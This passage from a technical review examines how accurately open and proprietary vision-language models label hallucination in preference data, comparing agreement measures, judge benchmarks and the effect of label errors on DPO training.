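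In *MiniCPM-o 4.5*, Cui, Xu and colleagues (April 2026) used RLAIF-V as the last training step for a model that watches, listens and speaks at the same time. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 24.3%, close to the 23.9% of Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash. They say that training on still images also reduced hallucination in live use, but the only streaming benchmark they report measures win rate against other models, not hallucination rate.

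Neither of these two later reports names the labeler when describing the method, so they can't show whether a peer is enough for a more capable student. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM V 4.6*, the page for a smaller model released in May 2026, lists RLAIF-V among the team's projects but doesn't mention using it to train that model. The whole series also comes from the group behind *RLAIF-V*, with several authors in common. The method's continued use through 2026 shows that it is practical enough for its inventors to keep in models they release, but this is weaker evidence than adoption by an independent team.

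## What the published agreement figures measure

Li and colleagues, who built VLFeedback, report that its GPT-4V labels agree with people 76% of the time. *Silkie*, also by Li and colleagues, reports 83.1%, and Yu and colleagues report 92.3%. The difference matters because Yu and colleagues compare their figure with 96.7% for open-model labels and conclude that the open-model data are better.

All three figures describe GPT-4V's labels in versions of the same dataset, but the checks behind them had little else in common:

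| Agreement | What people judged | Effect of a tie | Pairs checked | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | Which answer is better overall | Not stated | 100 | Three annotators |
| 76% | Which answer is better overall | Not stated | 200 | Six volunteers in two groups |
| 92.3% | Whether the preferred answer is at least as good, probably in trustworthiness | Counts as agreement | Not stated | Not stated |

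Chance could explain the gap between 83.1% and 76%, because two checks of the same labels can easily differ by up to nine points with samples of 100 and 200 pairs. Three annotators judging 100 pairs each would give 300 verdicts, but no whole number out of 300 comes to 83.1%. The 83.1% figure therefore probably excludes some verdicts, perhaps those where an annotator saw no difference.

The 16-point gap between 76% and 92.3% must have another explanation. People may agree more readily about hallucination than about overall quality, but how ties were handled could account for the whole gap.

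### Strict accuracy and lenient agreement

Both datasets leave out pairs whose answers the labeler scored equally, so every remaining pair has a preferred answer. People may still find the two answers equally good. If both describe the black dog and the television correctly, neither contains less hallucination, even though one is labeled as better.

Let $c$ be the share of pairs in which people also find the preferred answer better, $t$ the share in which they see a tie, and $w$ the share in which they find the rejected answer better. The three shares add up to one. Strict accuracy counts ties as errors, and lenient agreement counts them as successes:

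$$\text{strict} = c, \qquad \text{lenient} = c + t = 1 - w$$

Researchers can also make people choose a winner in every pair, or leave the ties out of the count. Suppose that people agree with the labeler on 70 of 100 pairs, see a tie in 26 and disagree on 4. The same labels then produce four different results:

| Treatment of ties | Formula | This labeler | A labeler that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
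| Ties are errors (strict) | $c$ | 70% | 37% |
| People must pick a winner, and guess when they see a tie | $c + t/2$ | 83% | 50% |
| Ties are left out | $c/(c+w)$ | 95% | 50% |
| Ties are successes (lenient) | $c + t$ | 96% | 63% |

Yu and colleagues use the lenient measure. Li and colleagues don't say whether their volunteers could call a tie. If they could, and ties counted as errors, ties in 16% of pairs would explain the gap between 76% and 92.3%. If they had to pick a winner, the gap would require about 33% of pairs to be ones they would otherwise have called ties. Both shares are plausible, though the calculation assumes that both groups judged similar pairs by the same standard.

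Each measure has a use. A pair that people would rank the other way trains the model towards hallucination, and lenient agreement shows how rare such pairs are. A tied pair does no such harm on average, but it teaches the model nothing about hallucination and may teach it some irrelevant habit of style. A dataset made up entirely of ties would have a lenient agreement of 100% and be useless for this purpose. Strict accuracy shows how many pairs carry the right lesson, but it doesn't separate useless pairs from harmful ones. With both figures, one can work out the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed ones:

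$$c - w = \text{strict} + \text{lenient} - 1$$

In the example this is 66 points. With only one of the two figures, it is unknown.

Neither measure covers the pairs that the labeler scored as ties. A labeler that ranks only the obvious pairs can therefore have higher agreement than a better labeler that also ranks the close ones. This makes an agreement figure hard to interpret without the share of pairs that the labeler scored as ties.

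### Two versions of one table

The history of *RLAIF-V* suggests how much the treatment of ties can matter. Both versions of the paper compare scoring by the number of rejected claims with scoring by the percentage. The May 2024 version gives each rule's "pairwise accuracy", while the later version gives its "human agreement":

| Rule | "Pairwise accuracy", May 2024 | "Human agreement", later version | Object HalBench rate after training, both versions |
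|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rejected claims | 70.0% | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Percentage of claims rejected | 58.0% | 83.3% | 27.1% |

The training results for these two rules, including those on MHumanEval and AMBER, are identical to the last decimal in both versions, so the labels are almost certainly the same too. Only the agreement figures changed, by 26.7 points for one rule and 25.3 for the other. The May 2024 version also tested a third rule, which averages the labeler's probabilities of "yes" and had a pairwise accuracy of 69.0%. The later version leaves this rule out.

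The first version never defines pairwise accuracy. The later version defines human agreement as the lenient measure, but the text beside its table of rules still uses the term "pairwise accuracy". The supplement to the 2025 conference paper has the higher figures and the same leftover term.

A change from strict accuracy to lenient agreement would explain both increases if people saw ties in about a quarter of the pairs:

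| Rule | People agree ($c$) | Tie ($t$) | People disagree ($w$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rejected claims | 70.0% | 26.7% | 3.3% |
| Percentage of claims rejected | 58.0% | 25.3% | 16.7% |

This is an inference, since Yu and colleagues don't explain the change. One reason to believe it is that both rules require almost the same share of ties, as we would expect if the two sets of pairs came from the same pool of answers. A share of a quarter is also plausible, since 34 of 100 pairs were tied when Yu and colleagues compared pairs of answers by their GPT-4 scores on MMHal-Bench.

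But the later figures can't be a recount of the earlier verdicts. The three figures from May 2024 are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of 100 pairs, and no count out of 100 gives 96.7% or 83.3%. People probably judged a new sample, which may have had easier pairs, or they may have followed different instructions. Some of the increase could therefore be unrelated to ties.

If the inference is right, it mostly favors open-model labels. With a strict accuracy of 70%, most of the other 30% of pairs would be ties. In pairs where people saw a clear winner, counting rejected claims would have picked it 95% of the time, compared with 78% for the percentage rule. The 96.7% figure would still overstate how many pairs teach the model something about hallucination, because more than a quarter of the pairs it includes would be ties.

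### Sampling error in the four RLAIF-V figures

The later version of *RLAIF-V* gives the lenient agreement of four sets of labels but not the number of pairs that people checked. The sample behind the open-model figure of 96.7% must have been at least 30, because no smaller sample can produce that percentage (29 out of 30). The other two open-model figures, 90.0% and 66.7%, also match whole numbers out of 30, as does the 83.3% for the percentage rule. A much larger sample would rarely produce four such figures by chance. The GPT-4V figure of 92.3% doesn't fit a sample of 30 but would fit 26 or 39.

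These sample sizes are guesses, but they are useful for seeing how precise the figures could be. For a large sample of $n$ pairs with agreement $p$, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 76% from Li and colleagues, with $n = 200$, this gives a margin of 5.9 points, or a range from 70% to 82%. The formula breaks down for small samples with agreement near 100%. For 29 out of 30, its upper limit would be 103%. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard alternative that stays within the possible range:

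| Labels | Lenient agreement | Count that would fit | 95% interval for that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-level, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | 29 of 30 | 83% to 99% |
| Claim-level, OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | 27 of 30 | 74% to 97% |
| Direct scoring by an open model | 66.7% | 20 of 30 | 49% to 81% |
| GPT-4V's scores in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 24 of 26 | 76% to 98% |

With samples this small, the 34B model's 4.4-point lead over GPT-4V could easily be chance. Changing the verdict on a single pair would shift the result by about that much, and the margin of error for the difference is about 12 points. A study would need roughly 400 pairs from each dataset to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Unless Yu and colleagues checked far more pairs than the figures suggest, the comparison doesn't show whether open-model labels are more or less accurate than GPT-4V's.

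The difference between the 34B and 12B labelers is two pairs in 30, which is just as uncertain. The difference from direct scoring is much more certain. Even with 30 pairs each, a gap as large as that between 96.7% and 66.7% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Both versions of the paper favour the rule that counts rejected claims, by 29 to 25 out of 30 in one and 70 to 58 out of 100 in the other. Either advantage alone could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation if the two versions used separate samples.

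A larger sample would still not settle the comparison with GPT-4V, because the two datasets probably contain different shares of ties. VLFeedback usually pairs answers from different models, some much better than others, so people should find more clear winners there than in *RLAIF-V*'s single-model pairs. If the 34B model's strict accuracy is the 70.0% from May 2024, GPT-4V, with a lenient agreement of 92.3%, would have the higher strict accuracy if people saw ties in fewer than 22% of the VLFeedback pairs. Yu and colleagues don't report that share. Which model ranks higher could therefore depend on the measure used.

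### Agreement beyond chance

Two labelers can also agree by luck, and how often they do depends on the task. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would be expected if the two labelers gave their verdicts independently, each at their usual rate:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

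Suppose that a person and an open model each check the same 100 claims:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 84 | 6 |
| Person rejects | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 claims. Each accepts 90% of the claims, so by chance they would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore only (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. The model rejected just four of the ten claims that the person rejected. A model that accepted every claim without looking at the image would agree with the person 90% of the time, more than this one does, but its kappa would be 0. When most claims are true, raw agreement is a poor guide to how well a labeler detects hallucinations.

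Pairs are less prone to this problem. If the answers appear in random order and everyone has to pick one, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is $2p_o - 1$. Under those conditions, the 76% agreement between GPT-4V and the volunteers corresponds to a kappa of 0.52, and the 71% on the red-teaming pairs to 0.42, both moderate. The 0.41 for SHEEP's annotators is on the same scale, although they judged single answers rather than pairs.

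Lenient agreement needs a larger correction, because a labeler that guesses is right about half of the clear pairs and gets credit for every tie. Its expected agreement is

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

With ties in 26.7% of pairs, guessing would give 63.3% agreement. If direct scoring has the same share of ties, its 66.7% is barely better than guessing. Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, gives 0.09 for direct scoring and 0.91 for the 34B model's claim-level labels. The raw figures therefore understate the advantage of checking claims. The low value for direct scoring would also explain why training on those scores hardly reduced hallucination.

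### Human disagreement as a ceiling

In VLFeedback, the volunteers agreed with each other 76% of the time. No labeler can agree with all of them when they disagree, so 76% is a rough upper limit on a labeler's agreement with them, and GPT-4V reached it.

A good labeler can agree with the volunteers more often than they agree with one another, which is 76% of the time. If the volunteers make errors independently, that rate implies that each is right 86% of the time, so a labeler that was always right would agree with each of them 86% of the time. GPT-4V's result may therefore have room to rise by ten points, but not by 24. Comparing a labeler with the majority verdict of several people would raise the maximum possible agreement further.

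*RLAIF-V* has no such benchmark of human agreement for its four figures. If a second evaluator would accept the first one's choices only 92% of the time on the lenient measure, GPT-4V's labels would already match human consistency, and the 96.7% figure would need explaining because it would be higher than agreement between people. If people accepted each other's choices 99% of the time, both labelers would have room to improve.

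Agreement figures can also depend on what the judges see before they decide. To test GPT-4 as a grader, Yu and colleagues showed an annotator each of its verdicts and asked only for "agree" or "disagree". Agreement was 96 out of 100 on RefoMB and 85 on MMHal-Bench. This is also called human agreement, but it differs from the figure for preference pairs because GPT-4 could call a tie and the annotator could reject that call. An annotator who sees the verdict first may also go along with it in a close case, which would raise the figure. GPT-4 called 34 ties on MMHal-Bench and only 9 on RefoMB, so some of the 11-point difference could come from disputed ties rather than errors about which answer is better.

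Another approach is to remove unclear pairs before testing. For VL-RewardBench, a test of models as judges, Li and colleagues had people check every preference label and discarded ambiguous or incorrect pairs, which left 1,250. Without ties, strict accuracy and lenient agreement are the same and a judge that guesses scores about 50%, which makes models much easier to compare. But a model's score on VL-RewardBench doesn't estimate how many labels it would get right in a training set, because a training set keeps many of the close pairs that the benchmark removes, and the benchmark deliberately includes pairs that small models find difficult.

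## Independent tests of open and proprietary models as judges of hallucination

The teams that built VLFeedback and *RLAIF-V* each calculated their agreement figures on their own pairs. Judge benchmarks test every model on the same pairs and compare its judgments with people's, so they compare open and proprietary models more fairly. But most of them test whether a model can pick the better of two whole answers, while Yu and colleagues rely on an open model's ability to check one claim at a time.

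### GPT-4V's lead in early 2024

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 4,414 images with instructions from 14 datasets, covering captions, charts, mathematics and more. Six VLMs wrote about 17,000 answers. Six of the paper's authors then judged the answers' overall quality, not hallucination alone, in three tasks: scoring one answer from 1 to 5, choosing the better of two answers or calling a tie, and ranking a batch.

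GPT-4V did much better than the open models in all three tasks. With ties left out, it chose the same answer as people in 77% of pairs, compared with 65% for LLaVA-1.6-34B and 50% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Its scores correlated at 0.49 with human scores, compared with 0.18 and 0.23 for the two LLaVA models. When people saw GPT-4V's verdicts on pairs and only had to accept or reject them, they accepted 79%.

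A side experiment casts doubt on what the pairs measure. On a sample of about a tenth of the data, GPT-4V judged answers without seeing the image and still picked the answer humans preferred in 87% of pairs, excluding ties. Giving it a written description of the image raised this by only one percentage point.

### The gap in 2026

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) also studied this problem, using newer judges, in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. They corrected labelling errors in two benchmarks, MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench, and tested each judge with and without the image. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Corrected first" is a judging method explained below.

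| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | MLLM-as-a-Judge, no image | MLLM-as-a-Judge, corrected first | VL-RewardBench, with image | VL-RewardBench, corrected first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 75.8 | 61.1 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 73.4 | 56.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B (open) | 65.3 | 62.5 | 75.1 | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (open) | 65.4 | 65.5 | 71.2 | 56.0 | 60.0 |

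With the standard method, the open judges are about as accurate as the proprietary ones on MLLM-as-a-Judge. But all four judges do almost as well without the image, so their similar accuracy is weak evidence of how well they detect hallucinations.

The judges mostly followed a different cue, which was how informative an answer seemed. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. When people preferred the more informative answer, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with them 85% of the time. When they preferred the less informative one, it agreed only 26% of the time. The gap was 59 percentage points for GPT-4o, 53 for Llama and 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a serious fault in a hallucination labeler, because an invented detail makes an answer look more informative.

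To counter it, Zou and colleagues have the judge correct both answers against the image and merge the corrected versions into one reference text. The judge then compares the original answers with that text. For the photograph of the small black dog, it would have to remove the three invented dogs before choosing an answer. This takes about twice as long, but it raised the accuracy of every judge. The open 90B model came within a point of GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, while the 8B model was nearly five points behind. A large open model can therefore compare answers about as well as GPT-4o when it has to check the details. Even with this method, GPT-4o was right only 45% of the time when the less informative answer was better.

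GPT-4o was no longer a leading proprietary model by then, and a newer one did clearly better than the other models in a later test. *PROVE* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Qwen answer questions about medical images and then check the answers. Each checker's score is the chance that it rates a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.4 was the best checker, with 0.82 across all the answers. When the models checked their own answers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 and the other three scored between 0.64 and 0.65. Qwen, a family with many open models, was therefore level with Claude and Gemini, and the gap was between GPT-5.4 and the other three. Medical images require specialist knowledge, so the gap may be smaller for everyday photographs.

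Small open models can be very poor judges. *VIABLE* (2026) tests models as judges of answers meant to help visually impaired people. When an answer contained a single inserted error, Kimi-VL-A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, identified it in 15% of cases, and Youtu-VL-4B did so in 22%.

### VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench

The original results on VL-RewardBench show a much larger gap, partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the pairs. Of the 1,250 pairs, 749 concern hallucination. These come from *RLHF-V*, which uses human corrections, *RLAIF-V*, which uses open-model labels, and POVID, a dataset whose rejected answers are accurate descriptions with errors inserted.

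To find difficult pairs, Li and colleagues had four small open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and three versions of LLaVA, judge each candidate three times with the answers in random order. Humans then checked only the 3,785 pairs that all four models misjudged by majority vote, and kept 932, including the 749 on hallucination.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) did not filter pairs this way. Its 5,211 pairs cover six areas, from visual questions to coding and safety. The area closest to hallucination is "general correctness", which has 623 pairs of long answers. In each pair, a majority of three expert annotators judged one answer correct and found a major error in the other. These errors include faulty reasoning and serious omissions as well as false statements about the image. Another 1,200 pairs contain short answers to visual questions with a known solution.

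| Judge | VL-RewardBench, hallucination (%) | Multimodal RewardBench, correctness of long answers (%) | Multimodal RewardBench, short visual answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5 | 63.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 62.6 | 87.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.0 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2-90B (open) | 57.3 | 60.0 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B (open) | 38.4 | 57.8 | 55.8 |

On long answers in Multimodal RewardBench, Llama-3.2-90B scores within four points of the best proprietary model. With 623 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the gap may be due to chance. The scores also don't show that the models are good judges, since guessing would give 50%. Yasunaga and colleagues built the benchmark at Meta, which makes Llama, but they used the same prompt for every judge.

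The gap over the whole benchmark is larger, 72% against 62%, but much of it is unrelated to hallucination. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 95% on recognising socially biased answers, while Llama-3.2-90B scored 52%. The ten-point gap on short visual answers is more relevant and too large to be due to chance.

VL-RewardBench's filter puts some open models at a disadvantage. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the four filter models will score below 50%, even if it judges ordinary pairs well. Qwen2-VL-72B, a larger version of one of those models, scored 32.8% on hallucination. The problem also affects proprietary models, since GPT-4o-mini scored 34.5%. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random from the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models scored above 95%, so most of the difficulty comes from the filter.

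The size of the gap also depends on the test set-up. Over all 1,250 pairs, Li and colleagues found GPT-4o almost ten points ahead of Llama-3.2-90B, whereas Zou and colleagues found a lead of less than two with their corrected labels and their own prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.6% in the later test, ten points below its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the earlier one. Google's newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at judging, so the prompt, the labels or the number of votes per pair must matter a great deal.

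An open model labeled each pair from *RLAIF-V* by checking single claims, and people confirmed the labels. Yet four open models got these same pairs wrong when they compared whole answers. Checking claims can therefore succeed where comparing whole answers fails, but these pairs don't show how often, because people had already removed the ones with wrong labels.

### Open judges with proprietary teachers

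An open model can learn to judge from a proprietary one. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained the open model LLaVA-OneVision on 113,000 examples of judging. GPT-4o supplied the scores and reasons for about 73,000 of them. The other 40,000 are comparisons, of which 25,000 use GPT-4V's ratings from VLFeedback and 15,000 use human preferences from LLaVA-RLHF and *RLHF-V*. GPT-4o also wrote the reasons for these comparisons.

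Xiong and colleagues tested the result on MLLM-as-a-Judge and on 2,000 pairs from WildVision Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The percentages leave out ties.

| Judge | WildVision pairs (%) | MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs (%) | MLLM-as-a-Judge scores (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 73.6 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4V | 73.3 | 71.7 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 70.8 | 70.1 | 0.29 |
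| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 73.6 | 71.5 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.0 | 55.0 | 0.15 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 72.2 | 68.9 | 0.31 |

Without any training as a judge, the open 72B model was within three points of GPT-4V at choosing between two answers. Training on data from GPT-4o helped the 7B model far more than the 72B model, and it helped far more with giving scores that match people's than with choosing between answers. GPT-4V scored 71.7% in this study and 77.3% in the original study, although the benchmark is the same. Comparing a new open judge with the older figure would make its gap with GPT-4V look at least twice as large.

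These results concern overall preference. On VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues found that training as a judge raised the 7B model's accuracy from about 38% to 47% when it compared answers and to 53% when it scored each separately. On hallucination, the scoring version did nine points better than the comparing version. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the benchmark's data, because LLaVA-Critic's training pairs include VLFeedback and RLHF-V, two of the benchmark's sources.

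Open judges can be trained without a proprietary model's verdicts. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) took correct answers from an existing dataset and had a model change a visual detail, such as a colour or a number. A second altered copy also has faulty reasoning. The way the answers were made determines their ranking, so no judge has to rank them, although a proprietary model can still write the altered copies. After training on 3,000 examples, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters, improved from 66.3% to 69.1% on MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs without ties. This is close to the 71.7% that Xiong and colleagues measured for GPT-4V.

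The paper also reports that the trained model matches GPT-4o at scoring, with an average correlation of 0.457 against 0.439. But the two averages were calculated differently. GPT-4o's is the plain mean of its results on 14 datasets, and the trained model's plain mean is only 0.38.

### Checking single claims

Park and colleagues also provide evidence for splitting the judge's task. They paired correct answers with copies that contained only a visual error, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of cases. They then asked it directly about the detail in question. In 14.0% of all cases it got the detail wrong, an error of perception. In another 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly despite misjudging the pair. A direct question could therefore have caught more than half of its errors. This fits the explanation in *RLAIF-V* for why direct scoring gave such poor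 labels.

Direct comparisons of open and proprietary models on single claims are rarer. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) turns a VLM's explanation of its answer into questions about the image, which a second model then answers. Experts judged 95.0% of GPT-4o's answers to 210 such questions correct. When the open Qwen2.5-VL-7B replaced GPT-4o, the scores separated explanations of right and wrong answers slightly better (0.154 against 0.109). With the smaller Gemma-3n-E4B, the separation was 0.061. The results are encouraging for open models, but the measure is indirect because it depends on whether false explanations accompany wrong answers, and experts did not grade the open models' replies.

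By contrast, Llama-3.2-90B scores ten points below GPT-4o on the short visual answers in Multimodal RewardBench. Some of those questions require reasoning about space, time or social situations, which is harder than confirming that a dog is black. The labeler therefore has to be good enough at the visual task even when the questions are short.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task in which 27 teams built systems to mark the exact hallucinated characters in the SHEEP answers, which is more precise than judging a claim. Most teams used open models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and one used Claude Haiku 4.5. Many trained their open judges on the 15,200 answers with human marks. For example, *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) combines five open VLMs, some fine-tuned on human marks and others given six worked examples.

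One measure divides the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. If annotators marked "brown dog" and the system marked only "brown", the score would be 5/9, or 0.56. The best average across four languages was 0.51. Part of the shortfall must come from the annotators' own disagreement about which words are wrong. Flagging whole answers would be much easier. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) reports that 74.7% of the English training answers contain a marked hallucination, so a system that flagged every answer would be right about three times out of four.

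### Order, length and other measured errors

Weak judges often respond to the order of the answers. In Chen and colleagues' ranking task, LLaVA copied the example sequence "ABCD" in 88% of its replies. When *VIABLE* tested the effect of order, Kimi-VL-A3B chose the second position 52% of the time and the right answer only 23%.

A common remedy is to shuffle the answers, ask several times and take a majority vote. Seven votes raised GPT-4o's average on VL-RewardBench from 60.3% to 62.7%, but five votes lowered the accuracy of the open Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B by about two points each. Such a drop can be expected on difficult pairs, because voting reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones. If a judge's votes are independent and each has a 60% chance of being right on a pair, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32%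 of the time.

Length also influences proprietary judges. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 expand answers without changing their meaning, the average score given by GPT-4V rose by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and the average given by Gemini rose by 0.75. Even when Zou and colleagues used only answer pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 45 points depending on whether the better answer was the more informative one, and Llama's differed by 40.

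Models still often make errors of perception when they judge VL-RewardBench pairs. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 68% of the pairs about whether an object was present. Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 74% of the pairs that depended on counting, and the 72B version misjudged 56%, though there were only 60 such pairs. These rates apply to pairs chosen for their difficulty, but they show that a larger open model avoids some of a smaller one's errors.

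Judges vary widely in how much they prefer their own style. Chen and colleagues found only a slight preference in GPT-4V, but in *VIABLE*, Youtu-VL-4B chose its own answer 69% of the time and the right answer 8% of the time. A judge's preference for a related model can be negligible. When *PVFH-Bench* replaced its Qwen grader with GPT-5.4-mini, the leading Qwen model's score fell by only 0.8 points. The largest change, 4.6 points, was for Seed-2.0-Lite, a model from another family. It often denied that an object was present and then described where it would be, and the two graders treated such replies differently.

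All these tests use human judgment as the standard, which works well when hallucinations are clear. In *HALP* (2026), three experts agreed closely on 200 answers (kappa 0.89), and GPT-4's labels matched their consensus in 97% of cases. People do much worse on subtle errors. Participants in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) all rejected a claim about a toy gun that wasn't in the picture, but only 40% noticed that an object described as blue candy was a pacifier, and only 20% rejected a false suggestion that a boat was wooden. If three such people voted independently on the boat, the majority would catch the error about 10% of the time, so a model that caught it would usually be marked wrong.

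## Whether more accurate labels produce better models

More accurate labels seem to produce better models when the answers in the pairs stay the same. When the answers also change, who wrote them can matter more than who labelled them, so a dataset with more accurate labels can produce a worse model.

### Agreement and training results

Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B separately on four sets of labels, using the same amount of data each time. The table shows how often people agreed with each set's preferred answers, counting ties as agreement, and how the model performed after training on that set.

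| Labels | Lenient agreement (%) | Object HalBench, response level (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) | AMBER F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | not applicable | 54.5 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, direct scoring | 66.7 | 53.1 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim-level | 90.0 | 33.0 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4V, direct scoring (VLFeedback) | 92.3 | 37.9 | 72.8 | 82.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim-level | 96.7 | 20.6 | 80.5 | 86.0 |

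The labels with the lowest agreement barely changed the model, and those with the highest cut its hallucination rate by more than half. Between these extremes, the model trained on OmniLMM's labels hallucinated less than the one trained on GPT-4V's, even though people accepted OmniLMM's labels less often.

This inversion is weak evidence. If people checked only about 30 pairs per set, as seems likely from the percentages, the difference in agreement is less than one pair. The difference in hallucination is about 15 answers in 300, or five percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly eight points. The gap that needs explaining is the one between GPT-4V's labels and the 34B model's. Their agreement differs by 4.4 points, but the models trained on them differ by 17 points in hallucination.

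AMBER's two measures also disagree about the middle rows. F1 puts GPT-4V's labels ahead of OmniLMM's, while accuracy puts them behind. The reason lies in how F1 treats the answer "no". Let $T$ be the share of all questions to which a model correctly answers "no", and $E$ the share it gets wrong. Every error is either a wrong "no" or a missed one, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T+E}, \qquad T = \frac{F_1 E}{2(1-F_1)}$$

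For the model trained on GPT-4V's labels, $T$ is 65% of all questions, against 44% for the one trained on OmniLMM's. Subtracting $T$ from accuracy leaves the correct "yes" answers, which are 8% and 31% of all questions. Both models faced the same questions, so "yes" was the right answer to at least 31% of them, and the first model got at most slightly more than a quarter of those right. Its higher F1 comes from answering "no" very often and isn't evidence that it recognizes what is in the images better.

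Other figures from the same paper fit the trend less well. Labels that ranked answers by the percentage of rejected claims had only 83.3% agreement, but the model trained on them had a hallucination rate of 27.1%, lower than the rates for labels with 90.0% and 92.3% agreement. Two sets of labels with 96.7% agreement led to rates of 13.3% and 20.6%. Yu and colleagues don't explain this gap, which may come from differences in the number of pairs or training rounds.

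### What random errors do to DPO

Some of this looseness follows from the DPO loss itself, which tolerates random errors well. Take many similar pairs with a clear winner, and suppose that each label has a probability $e$ of pointing the wrong way. If the model gives all these pairs the same margin $m$ in favour of the truly better answer, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

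The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$. It reaches zero when $\sigma(m) = 1-e$, so the best margin is

$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

When labels are perfect, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no best margin, but when labels are coin flips, the best margin is zero and training has no average effect on the model. The table gives the best margin for error rates between these extremes. Its third column divides the margin by $\beta = 0.1$ to show how far the log-probabilities of the two answers move apart. The last column gives the average gradient at the first training step, which at error rate $e$ is $1-2e$ times the gradient from perfect labels.

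| Flip rate $e$ | Best margin | Shift in log-probability gap | Initial push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.48 | 34.8 | 94% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 22.0 | 80% |
| 33% | 0.71 | 7.1 | 34% |

Even with a third of the labels wrong, training still moves the model in the right direction. Flipping 10% of the labels weakens the initial training signal by a fifth rather than a tenth, because each wrong label also cancels a right one.

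Ties make the flip rate higher than lenient agreement suggests. With the share of ties inferred earlier for *RLAIF-V*, direct scoring would flip 45% of the pairs that have a clear winner, and the initial push would be only 9%.

The formula describes an ideal case. Real training usually stops well before the best margin, and a model that sees the same pairs several times can memorise individual wrong labels. The formula also assumes that labelling errors are random, which is the assumption most likely to be false.

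Suppose two labelers each get 100 of 1,000 pairs wrong, so both are 90% accurate. The first labeler's errors are scattered, so every kind of pair has a flip rate of 10% and a best margin of 2.20. The second labeler's errors are all in the 110 pairs about clocks, where the best margin is therefore $\ln(10/100)$, or −2.30. A model trained on the second set of labels learns to deny that clocks are present about as firmly as a model trained on the first set learns anything true. More data would help with the first labeler, since random errors average out, but with the second it would only reinforce the error.

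If GPT-4V regularly makes errors like its denial of the wall clock in VLFeedback, those errors would be of this second kind. A bias toward long answers or an open model's failure to read signs would be too. An agreement figure reflects how many such errors there are, but not whether they have anything in common.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores, so in methods with a separate reward model, such as LLaVA-RLHF, a more accurate reward model need not train a better model. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal model weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose two reward models rank every pair correctly, but one scores the accurate answer 1 point higher and the other only 0.01 points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first multiplies the odds of the accurate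 answer by about 22,000 and the second by 1.1. Training with the second would barely improve the model, and a reward model that was right 90% of the time with gaps of 1 point would improve it far more. Developers can rescale the scores, but that doesn't help if the gaps are wide in the test pairs and narrow between the answers that the model gives during training.

### The same questions with different answers

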